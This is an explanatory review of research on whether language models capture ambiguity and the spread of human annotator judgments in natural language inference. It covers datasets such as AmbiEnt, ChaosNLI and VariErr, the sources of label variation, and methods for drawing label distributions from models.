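# Do language models represent ambiguity and the spread of human interpretations?

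## What it means to represent ambiguity and disagreement

A text is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings, or readings. People often settle on different readings of the same ambiguous text, so their answers to a question about it vary. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 English sentence pairs compiled with the help of linguistics students. One pair is "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple". Nine crowdworkers judged how the two sentences relate. Five answered that the first leaves open whether the second is true, and four that it makes the second false. The four are right if the first sentence means that John and Anna are married to each other, and the five are right if it means only that each has a spouse, since that leaves open whether they are a couple.

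The workers' task was natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it (makes it false) or is neutral towards it (leaves its truth open). The share of annotators who chose each label is the item's human label distribution, here 0 for entailment, 0.56 for neutral and 0.44 for contradiction. A language model can also assign probabilities to the three labels, which form the model distribution. Whether comparing the two distributions shows how well the model handles ambiguity depends on why the annotators disagreed and what the model's probabilities represent.

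The same workers also labelled reworded versions of the "married" pair, so the cause of their split is easy to check. When the premise was "John and Anna are married to each other", all nine chose contradiction. When it was "John and Anna are both married", seven chose neutral and two chose entailment, presumably because those two took "both married" to imply that the spouses were other people. Across the ambiguous pairs in the experiment, most of the apparent disagreement came from people choosing different readings. Rewording the pairs raised agreement from 0.12 to 0.67 on Fleiss's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

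### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing information

Readers can also disagree about vague words, but a vague word has one meaning with unclear boundaries, while an ambiguous word has several meanings. LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity*, a section of an open semantics textbook, uses "tall" as an example of vagueness, since no particular height separates tall basketball players from the rest and competent speakers will disagree about the borderline ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), "bat" has two meanings but no such borderline cases.

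Missing information is also different from ambiguity. Someone with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters" has left out which sister, but the phrase has a single clear meaning. In a test that the textbook takes from the linguist Gillon, a sentence is ambiguous if people can truly affirm and truly deny it about the same state of affairs. Gillon's example is a man who drinks a glass of water every night and never touches alcohol. It is true in one sense that he "has a drink each night", and false in another. By this test, "John and Anna are married" is ambiguous, rather than just leaving out who their spouses are. Suppose that John is married to Mary, and Anna to Tom. A tax adviser can truly say that John and Anna are married, and someone correcting a wedding guest who has mixed up the couples can truly say that they are not. No such pair of true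 statements exists for "one of my sisters".

These distinctions are clearer in theory than in label counts. In one example, the premise says a stadium is "not large enough" although some forty thousand people squeezed into it, and the hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people". Three of five annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, attribute the split to the vagueness of "many", since annotators differed on how many people count as many. When information is missing, annotators should all choose "neutral", but often they don't, because they assume whatever is likely. In another example, Sir James nods after somebody calls a thing absurd, and the hypothesis is that he thinks it absurd. Of 100 annotators, 63 chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. Those counts come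 from ChaosNLI, a dataset that Nie and colleagues introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020).

Annotators can also agree on a label when a text has more than one reading. Jiang and de Marneffe found 124 items in which the meaning of a particular word could lead annotators to choose different labels, but in about 18% of them at least 80 of 100 people chose the same label. The distribution of human labels therefore cannot by itself establish whether a text is ambiguous.

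Theorists also disagree about what counts as ambiguity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* treats vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, with one expression standing for many more precise ones. Distinguishing the two is still useful for testing models, because someone can write out the two readings of "married" and check each separately, as Liu and colleagues did, but "many" has no short list of readings.

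### Why annotators disagree

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in annotation, as opposed to mistakes. She preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Liu and colleagues, summarising Jiang and de Marneffe, name three sources of this variation: ambiguous input, an underspecified task, and annotators' subjective attitudes.

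The "married" pair is a case of ambiguous input. When the task is underspecified, annotators have to make up their own rule. In one ChaosNLI example, the premise mentions that Nur Jahan's father served as Mughal Prime Minister, and the hypothesis is that her husband held that office. Annotators should choose contradiction if they assume that both sentences are about the same office-holder, and neutral if they allow that the two men served at different times. The guidelines do not specify which assumption to make, and of the 100 votes, 24 were for entailment, 45 for neutral and 31 for contradiction. Subjective attitudes matter most in tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic, where two people can understand the comment in the same way and still disagree about its toxicity.

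Jiang and de Marneffe called their third class "annotator behavior", which is narrower than attitudes and covers habits such as overlooking a small addition to the hypothesis. When a hypothesis repeated a fact from the premise and added "said the report", 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment, though the premise mentioned no report. The first class in their scheme, "uncertainty in sentence meaning", was broader than ambiguity because it also included guesses about what is likely. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), a position paper, renames that class "ambiguity in sentence meaning", which fits the John and Anna example better than the Sir James one.

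Annotator error is a fourth source of disagreement. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label 500 NLI items and give a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if no annotator who had given it still accepted their own reason. For example, one annotator had read a price of "5 or 6 cents" as support for "as much as $5", but later rejected that reason, as did the other three. Annotators upheld 88.6% of their own reasons, yet 37.6% of the items had at least one label that counted as an error.

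That last figure does not give the error rate of NLI data in general, because the items came from a pool on which earlier annotators had already split. An annotator who drops a reason after reading three others may also have been persuaded rather than careless. Some variation remained after the errors were removed, with the average number of different labels per item falling only from 1.76 to 1.50. A model that perfectly reproduced the raw human distribution would reproduce some annotators' mistakes as well as their interpretations.

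### Recognising readings and matching the spread

People who say that models "capture ambiguity" often conflate two claims. The first is that a single reader or model can recognise several interpretations of a text. The second is that a model's probabilities match the spread of answers across many readers.

People can disagree about a sentence's label even when each of them sees that it is ambiguous. Liu and colleagues showed their crowdworkers each ambiguous sentence with its possible interpretations and asked which ones were possible. On average, 93.7% of the workers accepted every true interpretation. So the workers who disagreed on the labels could, for the most part, see both readings, and they disagreed because the form allowed only one answer. The workers may have been generous, since they also accepted 46.7% of the distractors, which were paraphrases made by translating the sentence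 into Yorùbá and back, though some of those paraphrases may have been faithful enough to accept. It is also easier to recognise a reading that someone else has written out than to think of it unprompted. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the workers fell into two groups, each able to see only one reading.

A model can likewise succeed at either task and fail at the other. Suppose 100 readers label three versions of the "married" pair, and two models assign probabilities to the labels. The numbers below are invented.

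| Premise | 100 readers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Anna are married | 55 neutral, 45 contradiction | 0.55 neutral, 0.45 contradiction | 0.05 neutral, 0.95 contradiction |
| John and Anna are both married | 100 neutral | 0.55 neutral, 0.45 contradiction | 0.97 neutral, 0.03 contradiction |
| John and Anna are married to each other | 100 contradiction | 0.55 neutral, 0.45 contradiction | 0.01 neutral, 0.99 contradiction |

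Model A matches the readers exactly on the original sentence, but its probabilities don't change when the rewording removes the ambiguity. Suppose it also gives only "married to each other" when asked what the original sentence can mean. It may have learned only that hypotheses containing "not" tend to draw a mixture of these two labels. Model B is far from the human spread on the original sentence because it gives nearly all its probability to the label that fits the more familiar meaning. But it handles each reworded premise correctly, and suppose it lists both meanings when asked. Model A would rank higher in a study that scored only the first row, while Model B would rank higher if the study tested only whether models can list the possible meanings.

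Whether Model B is doing anything wrong depends on what its probabilities are meant to represent. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers interpret these probabilities in two ways. Some treat them as confidence, so that about 90 of every 100 predictions made with probability 0.9 should be correct. Others treat them as a forecast of human labels, so that for each text x and label k, the model's probability f(k; x) should equal the share of people who would choose k for x. The confidence standard applies to averages over many texts and assumes that each text has a correct answer, while the label standard applies to each text separately and assumes a population of annotators. If a model spreads its probability evenly over the labels, it may be predicting that people would disagree, or it may be unable to tell which label is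 right, and we can't determine which from the distribution alone. Baan and colleagues would use the distribution only to represent human labels and estimate the chance that the model is wrong with separate methods.

A distribution of human labels can also mean two different things. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that in the Sir James item each annotator may hold roughly the same graded belief, which the forced choice turns into different labels. The 63% for entailment would then approximate a single annotator's degree of belief. In the "married" pair, each reading leads to a definite label, so the 56% for neutral reflects how many people took each reading and need not match anyone's degree of belief. They drew this distinction from analysing examples and left experiments that could confirm it, such as asking annotators for sliding-scale judgments, to later work. If they are right, a model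 that matches two human distributions of the same shape can be reproducing a typical person's belief in one case and the share of people who chose each label in the other.

### Where a model's probabilities come from

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, it draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. Teaching slides from Stanford University show how to use the model as a classifier by giving it the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The same comparison works for NLI labels, though there are other ways to obtain a distribution. The model produces a score z for each token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, p(k) = exp(z(k)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ),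 where the sum runs over all tokens and τ is the temperature. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) explains that temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution and temperatures above 1 flatten it. Two options at 0.80 and 0.20 become 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2. Changing the temperature does not alter the ranking of the options or anything the model has learned about the sentence. An experimenter can therefore use it to move a model's spread closer to the human one without making the model any better at recognising readings.

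The scores depend on how a model was trained. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on example prompts with good responses, and then usually on pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferred. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes this sequence. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and developers usually train it with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked. Neither preference training nor training on checkable answers directly rewards a model for reproducing the proportions in which people would give each answer.

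The open Olmo 3 family is useful for comparison because it includes all three kinds of model. Its 7-billion-parameter base model learned from about 6 trillion tokens of text, while the later reinforcement-learning stage used only about 105,000 prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Instruct model also received the Think model's fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, because it improved mathematics and coding without making answers longer, and that both models then had reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Because their training overlaps, comparing Olmo 3 Instruct with Olmo 3 Think does not isolate the effect of training a model to reason.

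## How the spread of human interpretations is recorded

To obtain a distribution of human answers, researchers must decide whom to ask, how many people to ask about each item, and which answers to allow. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked 50 crowdworkers to judge each of about 500 sentence pairs. ChaosNLI, AmbiEnt and VariErr NLI reflect other choices. All four collections are in English.

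| Collection | Who answered | People per item | What they did | Source of the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlick and Kwiatkowski | Crowdworkers | 50, or 39 on average after filtering | Placed a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was | 100 pairs from each of five NLI datasets |
| ChaosNLI | Screened crowdworkers | 100 | Chose one answer | Mostly items on which earlier annotators had split |
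| AmbiEnt | Linguistics students, then an author | 2, then 1 | Chose every label that fitted and wrote a rewording for each | Pairs written or generated to be ambiguous |
| VariErr NLI | Master's students and an author | 4 | Gave labels with reasons, then judged the reasons | 500 items from ChaosNLI |

### Testing whether disagreement is noise

NLI datasets traditionally gave each item a single correct label, usually the majority vote of a few annotators. That makes sense if annotators differ only through random error, because such errors tend to cancel out. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this assumption. Their workers rated each hypothesis on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true", with the middle for hypotheses that the premise leaves open. The researchers dropped 14 workers whose ratings had little relation to the other workers' ratings and 37 who had given too few usable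 ratings. They also rescaled each worker's ratings so that a habit of using the ends of the slider would not be mistaken for disagreement.

If the disagreement about a pair is noise, its ratings should form one bell curve around the true answer, wider for harder pairs. If people hold two different views, the ratings should form two humps. For each pair, the researchers set aside 10 ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one with as many curves as the ratings seemed to need. They then checked which model gave the 10 ratings set aside a higher probability. Humps that came from chance would not reappear in those ratings, so a model that included them would predict worse.

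A single curve was enough for most pairs. The flexible model gave a second curve more than a fifth of the weight for 20% of them, and where the two models differed, the extra curves usually improved the predictions. In one of the split pairs, workers disagreed about whether "swatting" something means hitting it forcefully. A new group of workers would probably divide over such pairs in much the same way, which is good evidence that the disagreement isn't random noise. It is weaker evidence that both groups are right, because a mistake that many people make would also reappear in a new sample.

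Pavlick and Kwiatkowski ran a smaller experiment to test whether raters disagree because isolated sentences lack context, which people fill in differently. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for pairs of words to 0.41 for pairs of sentences and 0.56 for a paragraph and a sentence. For example, people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but after they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group leaned towards contradiction while a smaller group stayed near neutral. The researchers suspect that people give single words a default interpretation, and that a paragraph gives them more to reason from. But longer texts are also more tiring to judge, which could raise the variance by itself. The advantage of the model with several curves grew between words and sentences and then stayed flat, so tiredness could explain the last increase in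 variance.

ChaosNLI has more people per item and a simpler question. It contains 464,500 annotations, 100 for each of 4,645 items. Of the items, 3,113 come from SNLI, whose premises are image captions, and MNLI, which covers a range of genres. The other 1,532 come from αNLI, in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for how one event led to another.

Since the researchers wanted to measure disagreement, they could not use it to spot careless workers. Instead, they used easy items on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed. Workers had to get five of these right to enter and then pass a training phase. About one in ten of the items they saw afterwards was a hidden check. For the SNLI and MNLI items, 39.9% of workers failed the entrance test. The workers who remained averaged only about 92% on easy items, so a label with a few votes out of 100 may reflect only mistakes.

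The new majority differed from the old label on 22.6% of items overall: 10.64% in αNLI, 24.97% in SNLI and 31.77% in MNLI. In one SNLI item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the new 100 chose neutral. Part of the change is sampling error from having only five original annotators.

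The rates for SNLI and MNLI are also high because the researchers chose only items on which no more than three of the original five annotators had agreed. The changed labels make up 3.78% of SNLI's full development set (the portion reserved for testing models during their development) and 5.08% of MNLI's. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* also reports a pilot on 100 SNLI items that had drawn unanimous labels. With 50 new labels each, these items had an average entropy (a measure of how evenly votes are spread) of 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. So even items that a small panel labels unanimously can draw disagreement from a larger one, but disagreement is much less common in ordinary NLI data than in ChaosNLI.

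### Writing out the readings

The votes in these two collections show how people divided but not which meaning they had in mind. AmbiEnt records the meanings directly. Liu and colleagues put together 142 of its 1,645 items by hand, drawing partly on textbooks and existing datasets. For the rest, they started with items that two annotators had disagreed on in an older dataset. They grouped each with four similar items and had InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, write more pairs in the same pattern. They kept a new pair if a classifier gave more than one label a probability of at least 5%.

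Each surviving pair then went to two of the 37 linguistics students, who worked independently. They chose every label that some reading would justify and wrote a rewording to make each reading clear. An author merged their answers and could add readings that both had missed. Of 2,616 generated pairs, 1,503 made it into the dataset. In the finished collection, 35.2% of items have more than one label, which is how the researchers define an ambiguous item. That share depends on how they searched for ambiguity, so it is a poor guide to how often ambiguity occurs in ordinary text.

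In a sample of the ambiguous items, about 45% were pragmatic, meaning that the readings differ in what the speaker is using the words to do. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news. Another 20% depended on the meaning of a word, like "married", and 7.6% on the scope of an expression such as "not" or "many".

The nine crowdworkers who tested each ambiguous item first labelled the original pair, then judged which interpretations were plausible, and finally labelled the rewordings.

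The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ). P is the share of pairs of workers who gave the same label, averaged over items, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance from how common each label is overall. Nine workers split five to four on "John and Anna are married", so 16 of the 36 possible pairs agreed and that item contributes 0.44 to the average. Kappa was 0.12 on the original items and 0.67 on the reworded ones. If all three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and these kappas would mean that 41% of pairs agreed on the original items and 78% on the reworded ones.

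Nearly all the workers could recognise every reading. On 89.7% of items, the majority recognised every reading and also gave each rewording the same label as the linguists.

This is consistent with the canal example, where more text brought more disagreement. The rewordings in AmbiEnt make clear what the writer meant by a sentence, which a paragraph about a canal does not necessarily do.

The experiment is strong evidence that ambiguity can produce label disagreement. It doesn't show how much of the disagreement in ordinary datasets comes from ambiguity, because Liu and colleagues selected every item for being ambiguous. Estimating that share would require taking a random sample from an ordinary dataset, writing out the readings of each item that has several, and measuring how much of the disagreement disappears. The workers also labelled the rewordings just after comparing the interpretations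 side by side, which may have made the differences more obvious to them than to a fresh reader.

### Asking annotators to defend their labels

VariErr NLI has only four annotators per item, but it records the reasons for their labels. Annotators could give an item more than one label, and they wrote 1,933 reasons for 500 items. In a second round, they judged all the reasons, including their own, which produced 7,732 verdicts. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used only the annotators' verdicts on their own reasons to identify errors, so a label could still count as genuine variation even if the other three annotators all rejected it.

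By this rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (14.7%) were errors. The paper's larger figure, 37.6% of items (188), seems to include items where someone withdrew a reason but the label was kept, since 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 items.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried a peer rule, which keeps a reason if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. It left an average of 1.28 labels per item, fewer than self-checking did. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, that gives partial credit for overlapping sets of labels. Alpha was 0.35 before any checking, 0.50 after self-checking and 0.69 under the peer rule. Some of that rise is automatic, because the peer rule removes labels that the other annotators don't support.

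The two rules can give different verdicts on the same label. In the item about a newspaper's price, one annotator argued that "5 or 6 cents" contradicts "as much as $5". That annotator later withdrew the argument, but two colleagues accepted it. The label is therefore an error under the self-checking rule but valid under the peer rule.

### Whether the variation comes from items or annotators

The same four people labeled and judged every item in VariErr, so researchers can examine whether disagreement comes mainly from the items or from the people. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) modeled the chance that a judge accepts a labeler's reason. Their model starts with an average level of acceptance and adds separate effects for the item, the judge, the labeler and the pairing of labeler and judge. The variance of each effect shows how much acceptance depends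 on that factor.

| Source of variation | Variance, in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Who judged the reason | 1.16 |
| Which item it was | 0.94 |
| The pairing of labeler and judge | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the reason | 0.02 |

A typical judge accepted about 90% of reasons on a typical item. Based on the variance among judges, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76%, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept about 97%.

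Chew and colleagues conclude that the labels in VariErr fit individual truths better than a single truth with errors around it. The table only partly supports this. By their criterion, individual truths should produce labeler and pairing effects far larger than the item effect, but both are smaller than the item effect here. The largest effect comes from how strict the judge was, and strict and lenient judges may read the sentence the same way. The 16 pairings also include each annotator judging their own reasons, so part of the pairing effect may come from people favouring their own work. Chew and colleagues also warn that two annotators may agree because they share a bad habit, such as relying too much on overlapping words.

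The result also depends on how error is defined. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, the odds of one were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, but some of that relationship is circular because the researchers derived their marker of ambiguity from the annotations. When an error meant a label whose reason the annotator later withdrew, almost all the structured variation lay between annotators. Ambiguous items had slightly fewer of these errors, and annotators tended to stand by their choices on them.

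Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found lasting habits in the same four people. One chose neutral more often than the others, and another chose contradiction more often. A classifier given a single label and explanation, with the content of the item partly removed, identified the annotator 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Averaging 50 annotations raised this to 96.4%. The classifier may have relied partly on writing style, though, since the annotators also differed in how long their explanations were and how often they used words like "might". The result is also not independent support for Chew and colleagues, because both results depend on the same four annotators.

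The balance could be quite different in another task. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models produced to match sentences. Annotators' general tendencies accounted for 29.1% of the random variation, their reactions to particular items for 22.9%, and the items themselves for only 7.3%. *Who and What?* (2026) applies a similar division to ratings of harmful language, using over 300 features of the texts and up to 19 characteristics of the annotators, such as their age and whether they regard hate speech as a problem. Ratings like these leave more room for personal standards than NLI labels do, so their proportions should not be applied to NLI.

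Researchers can also look for properties of an item's text that predict disagreement. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested words that change which inferences are valid. If some dogs bark, then some animals bark, so "some" lets a reader move to a more general term. "No" lets a reader move to a more specific term instead. If no dogs bark, then no puppies bark, but other animals might. Annotators who lose track of this could give the wrong label, so one might expect such words to increase disagreement.

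Choi used an automatic tagger to sort the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI by whether the hypothesis contained a word that reverses or blocks the move to a more general term. Items with such words had slightly higher entropy, but the sorting explained only 3.3 to 3.6% of the variation in entropy, and a model with 20 formal features explained 5.0%. The small difference in entropy could become negligible if the tagger's mistakes were related to entropy. On 498 items shared with VariErr, Choi also found no detectable difference between the groups in the share of errors or in the kinds of explanation people gave.

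These figures may be low partly because ChaosNLI left out most items on which people agree, which narrows the range of entropy to explain. They also don't measure ambiguity. The ambiguous sentence "John and Anna are married" contains none of the words Choi's tagger looks for, and most of the ambiguity in AmbiEnt is pragmatic or lexical. So ambiguity could explain a good deal of the disagreement even if formal structure explains very little. Features of the text predict disagreement somewhat better in offensive and hateful language, where *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variance. Its models had the most trouble with items on which people took opposite sides.

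### Distributions, sets of readings and errors

Researchers still disagree about what a dataset should record. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue for recording the full distribution of judgments. They say that if people reliably draw different inferences from a sentence, a language system should pass that uncertainty on so that it can be handled differently in each application. With a distribution, researchers also don't have to decide what a sentence means, and they can represent disagreement over vague words as well as ambiguous ones.

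A distribution over labels also records how common each answer is, which a set of labels does not. In AmbiEnt, the sentences about the cat and about John and Anna have the same set of labels, neutral and contradiction, but the workers split seven to two on the first sentence and five to four on the second.

Liu and colleagues object that a distribution treats ambiguity as disagreement between people, when most of their workers could see all the readings. They would record a set of labels, with a rewording to explain each one. One of their items shows a problem with recording votes. It is March, a couple plans to marry "next December", and the hypothesis is that they plan to marry next year. "Next December" can mean the coming December, which makes the hypothesis false, or December of the following year, which makes it true. Neutral is wrong under both readings, but two of the nine workers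 chose it, presumably because they couldn't tell which December the speaker meant. Nobody chose neutral for either rewording. A model that reproduced the original votes would therefore assign 22% of its probability to a wrong label.

Votes also miss an ambiguity when annotators agree on the label. AmbiEnt does not fully solve this problem, because it includes only ambiguities that change the label.

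Sets of readings are also hard to compile. Liu and colleagues cite a count in which 5% of the sentences in one collection had at least 650,000 possible analyses, including every way of combining words like "every" and "some". Someone has to choose which of these to include, and experts don't always agree. When AmbiEnt's four validators judged the same 50 items, their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 on whether entailment belonged in the set but only 0.44 for neutral.

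Errors are a concern for both kinds of record, but they are more serious for distributions, where every slip adds to the apparent spread. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four annotators, because a lone dissenter among three may have clicked the wrong button. It cites an estimate that two people making a random mistake might be 100 times less likely than one person making one. Requiring four annotators is a sensible precaution against wrong clicks, but it does not help when several people misunderstand a sentence in the same way.

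Discarding rare labels doesn't work well either. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the VariErr labels by how many of the 100 ChaosNLI workers had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular labels, only 35 were errors by the self-checking rule. That is more than twice the error rate for all labels, but deleting all 100 would also have removed 65 labels that an annotator still defended after reading the alternatives.

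How much of the spread is error depends on the task and on who decides. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a position paper that argues for preserving human variation, cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated AI responses. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. In VariErr, the choice between self-checking and peer review matters most for the label "neutral". Of the 153 reasons for neutral that failed at least one of the two checks, 92 failed only peer review. People might also choose "neutral" when they see two readings and can't decide between them, so error and interpretation are hardest to tell apart for the label where ambiguity is most likely to matter.

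The evidence is strong enough to reject the practice of keeping only the majority label, but it doesn't show that the raw distribution of labels records interpretations. To record those, researchers would need to ask many people which reading they took, and none of the four collections was made this way. AmbiEnt's workers said which readings were possible, not which one they had used when they chose a label. VariErr's explanations come closer, but they come from four people with unusual training, and the 100 crowdworkers who labelled the same items in ChaosNLI didn't have to explain their labels.

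## How a distribution is drawn from a language model

A language model computes probabilities for the next token, not for the readings of a sentence. To compare it with people, researchers have to decide what to ask it and what to count, and these choices can produce very different distributions from the same model. The examples below return to the pair "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple". All the model figures for this pair are invented.

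### First-token probabilities

The researcher shows the model the premise, the hypothesis and three numbered options (1 for entailment, 2 for neutral, 3 for contradiction), and asks for a number. The model's probabilities for "1", "2" and "3" as the first token of its answer might be 0.02, 0.16 and 0.72, with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens. Dividing each of the three probabilities by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.02 for entailment, 0.18 for neutral and 0.80 for contradiction.

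Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, used this method on ChaosNLI. If V(j) is the set of tokens that count as an answer for label j, the probability of the label is

p(j | x) = Σ P(t | x) for t in V(j), divided by the same sum over the tokens of all the labels.

Reading the distribution from the model's token probabilities takes only one run per item, but the developer has to make those probabilities available. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not return any when Lee and colleagues ran their tests. OpenAI's interface for older models returned only the five most likely tokens, so an option outside the top five counted as having zero probability. The method also works poorly when the answer takes several tokens, because the token that determines the label may come at a different position each time.

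The order of the options matters too. Lee and colleagues shuffled them, which stops a preference for one position from always favouring the same label. But shuffling can make a biased model look uncertain. If a model always chose option 1, averaging over every order would give each label a probability of one third.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that first-token probabilities are usually much more concentrated than human opinions. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) found that these probabilities can be misleading even when the correct distribution is in the prompt. They told models the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the coin's.

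### Repeated sampling

Researchers can instead run the same prompt many times and count the answers. Lee and colleagues drew 100 answers per item, to match the 100 annotators in ChaosNLI, and estimated p(j | x) as the fraction of runs that returned label j. At a temperature of 1 and with one-token answers, these fractions approach the first-token probabilities, so they add no information beyond them. But sampling works with closed models and with models that reason before they answer.

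Repeated sampling is costly and noisy, and the spread it measures depends on the temperature. If the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.80 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises that probability to 0.89. About 31% of batches of ten answers would then contain only contradiction, and the researcher would record no spread.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) combines 40 answers from a model, ten at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. At temperature 0 a model should always give its top answer, so about a quarter of the 40 answers will be that one however uncertain the model is. The paper also reports results for each temperature separately and cautions that varying the temperature is not the same as human disagreement.

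Sampled answers also depend on how the researcher presents the options. Lee and colleagues scored models by their Jensen-Shannon distance from the human distribution, which is 0 for a perfect match. When they sampled answers from OPT-IML-Max, a 30-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, the distance was 0.280 with numbered options and 0.233 when the model wrote the label's name. For Stable Vicuna, a chat model, the distance with numbered options was 0.328 when estimated from first-token probabilities and 0.504 when estimated by sampling. The two methods should roughly agree, so the gap suggests that something else affected the result, perhaps answers that matched none of the options. Lee and colleagues then chose the procedure that suited each type of model, which is practical but makes the models harder to compare.

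People are also sensitive to wording, though perhaps less so than models. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compares versions of a task in which people or models labelled tweets as offensive or hateful. Across versions, the share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points for models and 3.3 for people. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. People and models were not given the same versions, so these comparisons are rough. When the questions about offensiveness and hate speech appeared together, the share of tweets labelled offensive fell by about 6 points for people but rose by about 2.7 for models. Copying the annotators' instructions into a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the wording affects models and people in the same way.

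Some researchers use a model's sensitivity to wording to produce a spread of answers. One method in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) asks a question in five paraphrases and counts the answers. This spread shows how much the model's answer depends on the question's wording, which may have little to do with whether the sentence is ambiguous.

### Stated proportions

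The researcher can also ask the model what percentage of annotators would choose each label. For the "married" pair, the model might write "entailment 5%, neutral 50%, contradiction 45%". Researchers can collect these stated proportions without access to the model's probabilities or a large sample of answers. The numbers don't always add up to 100%, so *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* rescales them. It also discards unusable answers and averages three attempts.

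A prompt for the human distribution has to be about how people would label the item. The question "How likely is it that the label is neutral?" could instead be about the model's confidence, which Baan and colleagues would keep separate from the human distribution.

Meister and colleagues compared stated proportions with first-token probabilities on survey questions about politics, values and books. They asked each model to answer as a particular group, such as Democrats or women. They also had the models write 30 answers in a row, as if 30 members of the group had replied. The table gives the average distance from the real survey results, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal.

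| Model | First-token probabilities | First-token, temperature adjusted | 30 answers in a row | Stated proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic Opus | not reported | not reported | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Anthropic Haiku | not reported | not reported | 0.309 | 0.254 |

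The unadjusted first-token probabilities did worse than giving every option the same probability, which would score 0.363. For GPT-4, the main problem was that the probabilities were too concentrated, since changing the temperature alone halved the distance. The same adjustment barely helped Llama 3.

Meister and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns a "knowledge-to-simulation gap", and it ranges from 9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 44% for Opus. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because even 30 perfectly random draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. The model also writes its 30 answers as a single list, so later answers can balance earlier ones, which can't happen across 30 separate runs.

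Crowdworkers also estimated the survey results for the American opinion questions and the books. Their estimates had an average distance of 0.250 from the actual results, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated proportions. Meister and colleagues don't find GPT-4's smaller distance encouraging, because people are known to be poor at guessing the views of the opposing political party.

### Pooling several models

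Another method is to ask several models and treat each as one annotator. If five of nine models answered neutral and four answered contradiction, their answers would match those of the nine crowdworkers exactly. But each model might repeat its own answer in every run. The spread would then come entirely from differences between models, and none would need to represent more than one reading.

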